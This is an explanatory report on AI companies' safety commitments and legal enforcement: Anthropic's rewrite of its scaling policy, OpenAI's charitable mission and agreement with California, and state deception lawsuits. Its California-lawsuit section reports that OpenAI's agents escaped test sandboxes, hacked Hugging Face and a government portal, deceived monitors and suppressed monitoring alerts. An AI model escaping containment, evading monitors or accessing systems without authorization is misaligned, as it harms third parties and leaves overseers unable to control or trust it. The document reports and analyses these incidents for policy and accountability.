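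Version 3.0 abolished a threshold when Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below it. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, the lower of two for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, so Anthropic did not invent it in response to one model. Karnofsky's early push also makes it unlikely that the company's dispute with the Pentagon caused the change, as Engadget's full headline might suggest. Crossing the lower threshold would mainly have obliged Anthropic to explain how it was controlling the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, and it had already published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6.

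### A second document for California

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, warning that without the law, AI companies might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. On December 19 it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, becoming the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework sorts models into risk tiers and describes Anthropic's approach to safeguards, safety incidents and protecting model weights. The RSP remained a separate, voluntary policy.

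Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, objects that the compliance framework is "significantly thinner" than the RSP because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic was therefore legally bound only by the vague framework, not by the more detailed RSP. Gallagher expects that if the most safety-conscious company promises as little as possible under the law, others will too.

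Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the charge directly. When it published the compliance framework, it said the RSP would describe what it considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it. Version 3.0 of the RSP adds that the company wants to keep the RSP focused on the most severe risks. These reasons explain why there are two documents, but not why the compliance framework has to be vague. The framework also covers some subjects that the RSP doesn't. Version 3.0 dropped nuclear and radiological weapons without explanation, along with references to hacking, and the framework covers all three.

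SB 53 would not have prevented the rewrite even if Anthropic had designated the RSP as its legal framework, because Anthropic published the new version and its reasons on the day the change took effect. But because Anthropic kept the RSP separate, California could not penalize the company simply for failing to follow the RSP while the old promises were still in it.

In December, Anthropic had also written that the law would ensure companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than ten weeks afterwards, it abandoned its best-known commitment. The company could reply that it did not do so quietly, and that the sentence was about transparency, which version 3.0 increased.

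### Had Anthropic really promised?

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that its escape clause specifically covered the case where competitors did not make similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks it was more than an impression. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it accountable. Hubinger defended the policy just as firmly in 2023, when he told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had meant only that it stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic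 would never change them. Habryka replied that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples people gave of who had promised what and who had relied on it. But outsiders could reasonably take the text literally. By Hubinger's own description, the commitment was in bold type on the second page of the 2023 version. The exception was in a footnote. Someone who decided to work at Anthropic because of the promise had better grounds for complaint than someone who had only misread a slogan.

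Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who had predicted in July 2024 that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that building leading models requires enormous sums, and that the investors and computing companies providing the money would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. In their view, even a company founded for safety would have to act like a profit-maximizing one or fall behind.

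The prediction was right about the outcome, but the evidence for its explanation is weaker. Anthropic's published reasons concern competitors and governments, and they don't show that investors demanded the change. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because staying among the leading AI companies requires investors' money. "Easily" was also an overstatement, since Karnofsky describes a year of laborious work to replace the policy, and Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards that the old one had produced.

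### An open revision or a strained reading

Williams and Freund see three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise until it became inconvenient and then use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

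Anthropic also rejected the option of defining the missing safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, writing that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The promise to pause would have formally remained, but outsiders would have had to argue about definitions, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex. Withdrawing the promise openly at least made the company's position clear.

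Mowshowitz agrees that breaking a promise openly is better than breaking it silently, and he thanked Anthropic for its openness. But he insists that the company should still face consequences, because people had relied on the promise and will find it harder to trust the next one. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should never have published it and should answer for doing so. Karnofsky would prefer people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad.

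Both sides have a point about incentives. If critics treat an open revision as harshly as a hidden breach, companies will prefer the hidden breach. If critics don't object to open revisions at all, a company can take credit for a demanding promise and drop it without consequence when the time comes to keep it. It seems best to criticize open revisions, but less harshly than hidden breaches, although critics can't coordinate their reactions that precisely.

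### What the withdrawal cost, and what outsiders can still do

The damage to Anthropic was mostly to its reputation. According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage presented the change as a retreat from the company's core safety promises. Some of the harshest criticism came from people in the AI safety community, where Anthropic had been unusually trusted, and some of them concluded that no AI company's commitments were worth anything. Customers and investors could have hurt the company more, but they had little reason to object when it stopped promising to interrupt its own business.

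Withdrawing the promise changed little at first, because the existing safeguards remained and Anthropic had not been about to pause. It will matter more when a model becomes dangerous enough that the old policy would have required safeguards the company doesn't have. Anthropic will then have to explain itself in a Risk Report, which Williams and Freund think will cause less alarm than a pause. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic when they weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Three months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI left its promise to halt out of its legal framework, but there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic.

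Schimmelfennig's idea of entrapment explains the outcome fairly well. Building classifiers was difficult but affordable, so Anthropic did it. Pausing for years while rivals continued would have hurt the company far more than a few weeks of bad headlines. Four American banks had made a similar calculation when they left the Equator Principles.

Anthropic keeps previous versions of its policy on its website and marks the differences between many of them, so critics can still quote the old text and more easily document a retreat. Tracking the changes is becoming more work, however, because revisions are more frequent. The first version went 13 months without revision, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, dates from July 8 and is the fourth revision since February. Readers' comments on version 3.0 led to clearer wording in version 3.1, including in the definition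 of the threshold for automating AI research.

The new commitments can also serve as yardsticks. Anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and whether it lowers roadmap goals it has failed to reach, something it promised to "strive to avoid". Karnofsky hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports, and that a good one from Anthropic will put pressure on the others. He admits that the policy's text does not ensure that the reports will be good.

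He also predicted that such a policy would not lead any leading company to slow its development significantly on its own. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is some evidence against that prediction, though the Hugging Face break-in had given the company other reasons to pause.

Giving someone outside the company a say in any changes is a better protection against rewriting. The Bangladesh Accord's brands could not change its rules alone, because unions held half the votes on the steering committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the people who relied on the promise to pause had no vote.

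Outsiders can also hold a company to the reason it gave for withdrawing. If Anthropic can't act alone because competitors won't stop, it should be pressing hard for rules that bind everyone, and Williams and Freund thought it was doing less than its own argument called for. In a later policy proposal, Anthropic urged Congress not to override state AI laws without enacting a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures the company recommends. Campaigners can now compare its lobbying on each bill with that position.

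## OpenAI's charitable mission and the state attorneys general

Anthropic controlled the document that contained its promise to pause, so it could withdraw the promise. OpenAI's oldest promise is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, will benefit all of humanity. This promise is vaguer than anything in a safety framework, but OpenAI has found it much harder to drop because its founders set it up as a charity in 2015, and state attorneys general can hold a charity to its purpose.

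### A purpose that binds the assets

OpenAI's founders stated its purpose in the certificate of incorporation they filed in Delaware. OpenAI would fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. They wrote that this technology "will benefit the public" and that OpenAI would try to release it as open source "when applicable". The certificate made OpenAI's property "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes and barred the use of its income or assets for any private person's benefit.

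A coalition of nonprofits and unions quoted these passages in San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It pointed out that the law treats everything owned by a charity operating in California as held in trust for its charitable purpose. The charity can change its plans and staff, but it cannot divert the assets to private profit. When nonprofit health providers converted to for-profit companies in the 1990s, California regulators made them put the full value of their charitable assets into independent foundations.

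The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who misuses the money. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, so the attorney general acts on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

OpenAI's charitable purpose is still imprecise. The OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of principles, supports almost opposite courses of action. One passage says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, which justifies racing ahead. Another commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

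OpenAI later removed the sentence about open source from its purpose clause. The coalition argued that OpenAI could not lawfully use assets it had acquired under the old wording to pursue the new mission.

### Public Citizen asks who is in control

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit's board. Four years later the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and several directors who had opposed him left.

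The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen took this as a sign that the subsidiary was controlling the charity. On January 9, 2024, Public Citizen (2024) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and quoted the purpose OpenAI had registered in the state: research to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It asked Bonta to investigate and, if appropriate, to seek OpenAI's dissolution and put its assets to charitable use. In *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen suggested giving the money to foundations for AI ethics and safety.

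Public Citizen used OpenAI's charitable mission as a yardstick, but asked whether the charity's board still controlled the charity's business instead of whether ChatGPT benefits humanity. This made the test much easier, because lawyers know how to argue about control and nobody can easily establish a benefit to humanity.

Officials took no visible action until OpenAI wanted to restructure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. On December 6, a deputy of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked what they were worth and how it planned to transfer them. CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025) also reports that Meta, a competitor, urged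 Bonta to block the change. Later in December, OpenAI announced that it was considering a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit would own a share of it but no longer control it.

### The petition and OpenAI's reply

The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025) reports that more than 50 California organizations petitioned state Attorney General Rob Bonta on April 9, 2025. They asked him to sue to stop the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets, and transfer those assets to a genuinely independent nonprofit.

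The coalition argued that the 2019 arrangement had been lawful only because the nonprofit's board clearly controlled the subsidiary. It said the failed dismissal of Altman showed that the board could not use that control, and that the new plan would remove it altogether. The coalition also objected to how OpenAI divided its profits. Microsoft had rights to up to 75 percent until it recovered its investment, while the nonprofit would receive nothing for years and no more than 2 percent for some time after that.

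Former OpenAI employees also wrote to both attorneys general, but wanted a different remedy. According to Fortune, they asked the officials to make sure the nonprofit kept control, and warned that the restructuring would strip the two states of their oversight. An independent foundation would protect the charity's money but have no say over how OpenAI built AI, while a nonprofit that kept control could still influence this if its board chose to.

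On May 5, before it answered the coalition, OpenAI made a partial concession by announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. It attributed the decision partly to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Ten days later, its lawyers defended the revised plan in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They denied that OpenAI had breached any charitable trust and wrote that, according to an independent valuation, the nonprofit had received a stake worth the fair market value of what it transferred in 2019.

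They also used the mission to argue for the restructuring. They wrote that developing AGI cost far more than donations could cover, that investors disliked OpenAI's unusual structure, and that companies with no charitable mission would control AGI if OpenAI fell behind. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause, although OpenAI was defending a way to raise money, not withdrawing a safeguard.

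### Why the corporate form mattered

Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* says the central question is whether the people running the company day to day would be legally required to put the mission above profit. Under the 2019 structure they were, and OpenAI told investors in the subsidiary that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, only have to balance its stated benefit against the interests of its stockholders and of the people its conduct affects. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that no court had ever held such a corporation liable for failing its public mission, and in practice only its shareholders can enforce the mission. An ordinary company's mission statement is weaker still, because the company can usually rewrite it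 at any time.

OpenAI's mission was unusual because a public official with no financial interest in the company could enforce it. The first restructuring plan would have moved the business out of that official's reach. The revised plan kept the nonprofit in control, but the directors would still have been free to weigh the mission against profit when making decisions about safety. SoftBank had the right to reduce its investment if the restructuring failed, but it did not seem troubled by the revision, and its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed".

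### The mission and ChatGPT's teenage users

While the two states were reviewing the plan, news reports linked the suicides of several young people to their conversations with chatbots. On September 5, 2025, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that the company and its industry had to ensure that AI was deployed safely. "Doing so is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission," they wrote, adding that their offices would enforce the mission (MLex, 2025). They also reminded the board that its restructuring plan was "subject to review" for its effect on the mission (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, *Too Much Chatter?*, 2025).

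The 2015 certificate supported this reading, because it referred to technology that would "benefit the public", a standard that easily applies to a chatbot that endangers teenagers. OpenAI could have objected that its mission concerns AGI and that ChatGPT does not meet its definition of AGI. But the attorneys general were in a strong position to insist, because OpenAI had told Bonta in May that its recent investments depended on restructuring soon, so a dispute with either state could have been expensive.

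### From a mission to a list of duties

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta that turned its mission into specific duties (California Department of Justice, 2025). Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring either, in return for very similar commitments.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
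| Safety decisions | The corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests | What counts as a "safety and security" issue |
| Review of models | A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety and can stop a release | When the committee must step in |
| Young people | OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Which measures, and how effective they must be |
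| Public reporting | The corporation will report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission | What the report must contain |
| Meetings with California | Senior staff will be available quarterly, and a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year | What OpenAI must disclose, beyond "timely information" |
| Major changes | The nonprofit will give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to changes such as a new owner or mission for the corporation | Whether the state can stop the change without going to court |

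The first duty is the most important because directors of public benefit corporations ordinarily have to balance competing interests, and this duty removes that requirement on safety.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviews the company's models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, though he may attend all of the corporation's board meetings. A contract that OpenAI had to give the attorney general grants the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions. The committee can also halt a release that the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework would allow.

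OpenAI cannot end the agreement without Bonta's written consent, and a San Francisco court will settle any disputes. These terms protect the commitments far better than Anthropic's policy protected its promise to pause. But the agreement does not oblige OpenAI to keep the Preparedness Framework or set a penalty for a breach. It applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so the groups that petitioned for action have no right to enforce it.

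The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up.

### Critics compare the agreement with the mission

Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a $130 billion stake in the company, or about 26 percent. It adds that OpenAI did not answer questions about what would keep the foundation independent. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board.

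The campaign Not For Private Gain was more positive. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan, mainly because of the rule on safety decisions.

In September 2026 lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and from Encode, whose general counsel had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, published a more detailed assessment. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments, judged OpenAI compliant on five, and presumed compliance on eight more where nothing public suggested a breach. It classed the remaining seven as possible or partial failures, unclear, or not yet due. For example, OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board, and it had not yet done so.

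The eight presumptions show a weakness in the agreement as a public yardstick. The state can see the contract that gives the safety committee its powers and can question OpenAI's senior staff four times a year, but the public sees neither the contract nor the meetings. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty scoring the White House commitments, where a company could keep a promise without publishing proof. In OpenAI's case, an official may have the evidence, but outsiders do not know what he has done with it.

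The assessment also found that the safety committee, whose members are all part-time directors, had no dedicated staff that anyone outside OpenAI could identify. OpenAI had not explained whether the committee knew about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

### What came out of Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charity's mission for profit. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over as much as $134 billion to the OpenAI charity, according to *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI over nonprofit claims* (Lyn, 2026). He also wanted the court to remove both men from leadership and undo the 2025 restructuring. The agreement with California did not affect other cases, so his suit continued after the restructuring.

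The three-week trial in the spring of 2026 gave outsiders their best view of how the nonprofit worked. Kolter testified that his committee had formally asked for delays to two models, had delayed others by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. His testimony is real evidence against Weissman's charge that the nonprofit's control was illusory, although Not For Private Gain could not establish when the delays took place or why. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony that supported the critics, describing the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

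On May 6, before the trial ended, the coalition behind the 2025 petition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) cites evidence that OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they personally stood to gain. It also cites text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that the coalition thought raised doubts about who had chosen OpenAI's board. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the foundation's governance provided real oversight.

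The agreement gives Bonta some grounds for reopening it. He promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and recorded that he was relying "solely" on what the company had told him. The coalition alleged that OpenAI had withheld important facts, but the trial evidence it described mostly concerned the leaders' motives and relationships. The coalition would still have to show which material fact Bonta had lacked. Delaware hired its own financial adviser during its review, but the coalition apparently did not think this settled the question of the valuation.

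Twelve days later, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had argued that there was never a promise to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. According to Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026), legal experts thought he was unlikely to win.

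The jurors decided only that Musk had missed the deadline, although one of OpenAI's lawyers said they had found the lawsuit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance". They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict therefore neither cleared OpenAI of the coalition's charge nor limited what the attorneys general could do.

### The agreement in California's investigation

When Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, the press connected it with the agreement he had signed less than a year earlier. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a POLITICO report, noted that the agreement had required an internal committee to review the safety of each model. But when Bonta talked about the wider industry, he mentioned laws on consumer protection, competition,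 data security, privacy and civil rights.

Attorney General Bonta's office did not mention the agreement or the charitable mission when it announced a subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers only to a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks. California's November 16 complaint rests on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and not on charity law.

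Bonta's public accusation comes close to alleging a breach of the agreement. He blamed the break-in on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and the agreement forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. A breach would be hard to prove, however. The rule binds the directors and the members of the safety committee, but employees made the decisions that Not For Private Gain lists as doubtful, such as how to test an unreleased model and how closely to supervise it. California would have to show that the directors took part in those decisions and what they considered. Consumer law does not require that proof, and it provides a penalty for each violation.

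The agreement may still matter, because Bonta reserved all his rights when he signed it. His lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the corporation. Any penalty the foundation paid would come from the charitable assets that his office is responsible for protecting.

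## Lawsuits that treat safety promises as deceptive statements

Most companies have no charitable purpose for an attorney general to enforce, but the law forbids every business to mislead the public. This gives officials a way to sue over voluntary commitments. A company that falsely tells the public it isolates dangerous AI models from the internet during testing may break the law, even if it has no legal duty to isolate them. Between June and November 2026, at least eleven states sued OpenAI partly on this ground.

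### What counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC explained that a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

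The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It considers the overall impression a statement gives, so even a literally true statement can be deceptive if it leaves out something important.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. "Fraudulent" has a looser meaning here than in a criminal trial, since the state only has to show that the practice was likely to deceive members of the public. The state can also rely on breaches of other laws, which count as "unlawful" practices. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property. Florida's test closely follows the FTC's, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, which quotes the state's supreme court.

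These tests are hard to apply to promises because promises concern the future. If a company says "we will test our models" and later fails to, the statement was not necessarily false when the company made it. A plaintiff usually has to show that the company never intended to keep its word, or that the promise also described what it was already doing. AI companies' safety documents contain many such descriptions. A company that writes "we test our models in isolated environments" is making a factual claim about its current practice, and it continues to make that claim for as long as the page stays online.

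### Sales talk and statements of fact

Companies usually defend a safety promise as "puffery", the legal term for sales talk too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on. They can also argue that they were stating an opinion or a hope.

Two lawsuits by investors show how judges have distinguished general assurances from more specific claims. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed a case against the health insurer Cigna, whose code of ethics had stressed the importance of obeying the law. The court called such statements "a textbook example of puffery". Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors that safety came first, and had cited its accident rates as support. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, a federal judge let the investors' case proceed, and it ended in a $265 million settlement. Investors sue under different statutes from consumers, but courts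 treat puffery similarly in both kinds of case.

OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" resembles Cigna's statement. A statement that the company monitors its models during testing is more like Massey's figures, because records can show whether it is true. Companies therefore have a second reason to prefer vague commitments, which judges may consider too general to mislead anyone.

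### How privacy policies became enforceable

The FTC has already turned one kind of voluntary promise, the website privacy policy, into something close to law. In the 1990s the United States had no general law on what websites could do with personal information. Companies wrote privacy policies by choice, partly to persuade Congress that it did not need to act. From the late 1990s the FTC treated these policies as promises and brought deception charges against companies that broke them, as Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog describe in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014).

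In an early case in 1998, the FTC accused the website host GeoCities of passing on members' personal details after promising not to do so without permission. GeoCities settled. This approach succeeded where customers' own lawsuits often failed. When Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for research, a judge ruled in 2004 that the airline's privacy statement was not a contract with its passengers.

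The FTC gradually interpreted the policies as promising more than they stated. The drug company Eli Lilly had promised privacy to subscribers of an email service for people taking Prozac, then accidentally showed 669 of them one another's addresses in a single message. The FTC argued that the promise implied reasonable precautions, such as training staff, which Eli Lilly had not taken. By the same reasoning, an AI company that assures the public its test environments are secure may be implying that it has checked them.

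In 2004 the FTC also acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons. The company had promised not to rent out customers' information without their consent, then changed the policy and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones. The FTC treated the retroactive change as unfair. The case probably would not have helped critics of Anthropic when it withdrew its promise to pause, because Anthropic applied the change to future decisions and held nothing that customers had given it in exchange for the promise.

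Solove and Hartzog point out that companies settled nearly all of these cases, so after more than fifteen years there was no meaningful body of court decisions. They argue that companies' lawyers study the settlements as if they were precedents. The first settlement is often cheap, since the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it comes with an order that can be expensive to violate. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

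California codified the practice in a law that took effect in 2004, which requires websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. SB 53 has the same basic design.

In privacy cases, the people whose information a company misuses are usually the customers who received its promise. Many AI safety cases lack this connection. When an AI model breaks into another company's computers, that company may never have read or relied on anything the model's developer said.

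### California's charge that OpenAI misled the public

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face and what OpenAI had told the public about its testing.

According to the introduction, OpenAI gave assurances that its safeguards included robust monitoring and secure research environments, known as sandboxes, strong enough to keep models from causing damage outside them. It had also assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight.

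The state then sets out what it says was actually happening:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with its models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it, days later.
- It told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

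IBTimes UK cautions that the last figure refers to cases the company reported, not to 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as adding that the models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

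These assurances are more specific than a mission statement, so calling them puffery is a weaker defense. OpenAI could argue that "robust" is a matter of opinion, but whether anyone was watching a test is a factual question. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the attack OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

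The state may find it harder to show that the assurances mattered to consumers. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to write emails may not care how OpenAI isolates an unreleased model. The state alleges that the statements misled customers and the public, and it could argue that businesses choose an AI supplier partly for its security. It could also argue that people would think differently about buying from a company whose experiments might damage a hospital's computers. Either argument may persuade a judge, but neither is as simple as the case of a customer whose email address GeoCities passed on.

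The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an unpublished policy does not by itself deceive anyone, so this allegation is mainly useful as evidence that OpenAI's public statements were deceptive. If OpenAI told the public that it followed certain procedures and its staff did not follow them, the public statement was false. If the policies include the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI publishes, a court might have to decide what that document requires, which no judge did after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

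The caption of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law, but not SB 53, which separately bans misleading statements. The Unfair Competition Law gives the state a broader case because it covers statements about any subject.

### The parts of California's case that need no promise

California could pursue much of its case even if OpenAI had never mentioned safety, because it also alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI under the same law at the end of September, but only over unauthorized access, basing its case on California's anti-hacking statute. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports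 that the group did not claim to have been hacked itself, which may make it hard to show that it lost money or property. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

California's second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. The state argues that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. For this claim, the state does not have to show that OpenAI's assurances mattered to customers. However, a court would have to weigh the benefits of AI research against harms that have mostly not happened. The state's examples include attacks on power grids and hospital systems, but the complaint's introduction does not allege that OpenAI's agents have disabled either.

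California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, make it return money and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Each defendant would owe about $200,000 if the court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers.

### OpenAI's reply to California

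OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state had singled out one company for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the company's efforts since the attack extensive and transparent and said it took misalignment seriously.

According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems broke into places they should not have. If every leading developer has trouble controlling its agents, a court might hesitate to call OpenAI's testing unreasonable, although a whole industry can be careless. That could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, but other companies' difficulties have no bearing on the deception claim, which concerns whether OpenAI told the truth about its own monitoring.

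The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been since. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted summaries. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied stonewalling and said it had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state points to an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

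No court had ruled on these allegations when the press reported the filing in mid-November, and OpenAI's known responses are statements to journalists. Daniel Ho, a professor of technology law at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring, and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of the attack. Outsiders have lacked such evidence in almost every dispute over a safety promise because the company holds the records. Myrow adds that getting it through discovery depends on the case not settling first. Most of the FTC's privacy cases did settle.

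### Florida's ten counts

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT on June 1, 2026. Its complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, which says ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. The state denies this in the next paragraph, which reads in full, "Not so."

Despite this opening, only two of the ten counts rest mainly on what OpenAI said.

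| Count | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Unfair and unconscionable practices | Mostly dangerous design, along with false claims of safety |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | Statements about safety, abilities and testing, and missing warnings |
| 4 | Unfair collection of children's data | Breach of federal privacy rules |
| 5, 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | Harm caused by lack of care |
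| 7, 8 | Defective design and failure to warn | Harm caused by the product |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | The claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | Harm to the public from the conduct in the other counts |

The third count combines weak and strong allegations. Florida cites OpenAI's description of safety as a core part of its mission, which OpenAI can call puffery. It also complains that advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes, though the chatbot's screen has long carried a notice that it does. The strongest allegation is that OpenAI falsely represented ChatGPT as adequately tested, which the state can support with specific events. It alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's testing to launch a day before Google's new model, that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, and that the company's preparedness team later admitted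 the process had been "squeezed".

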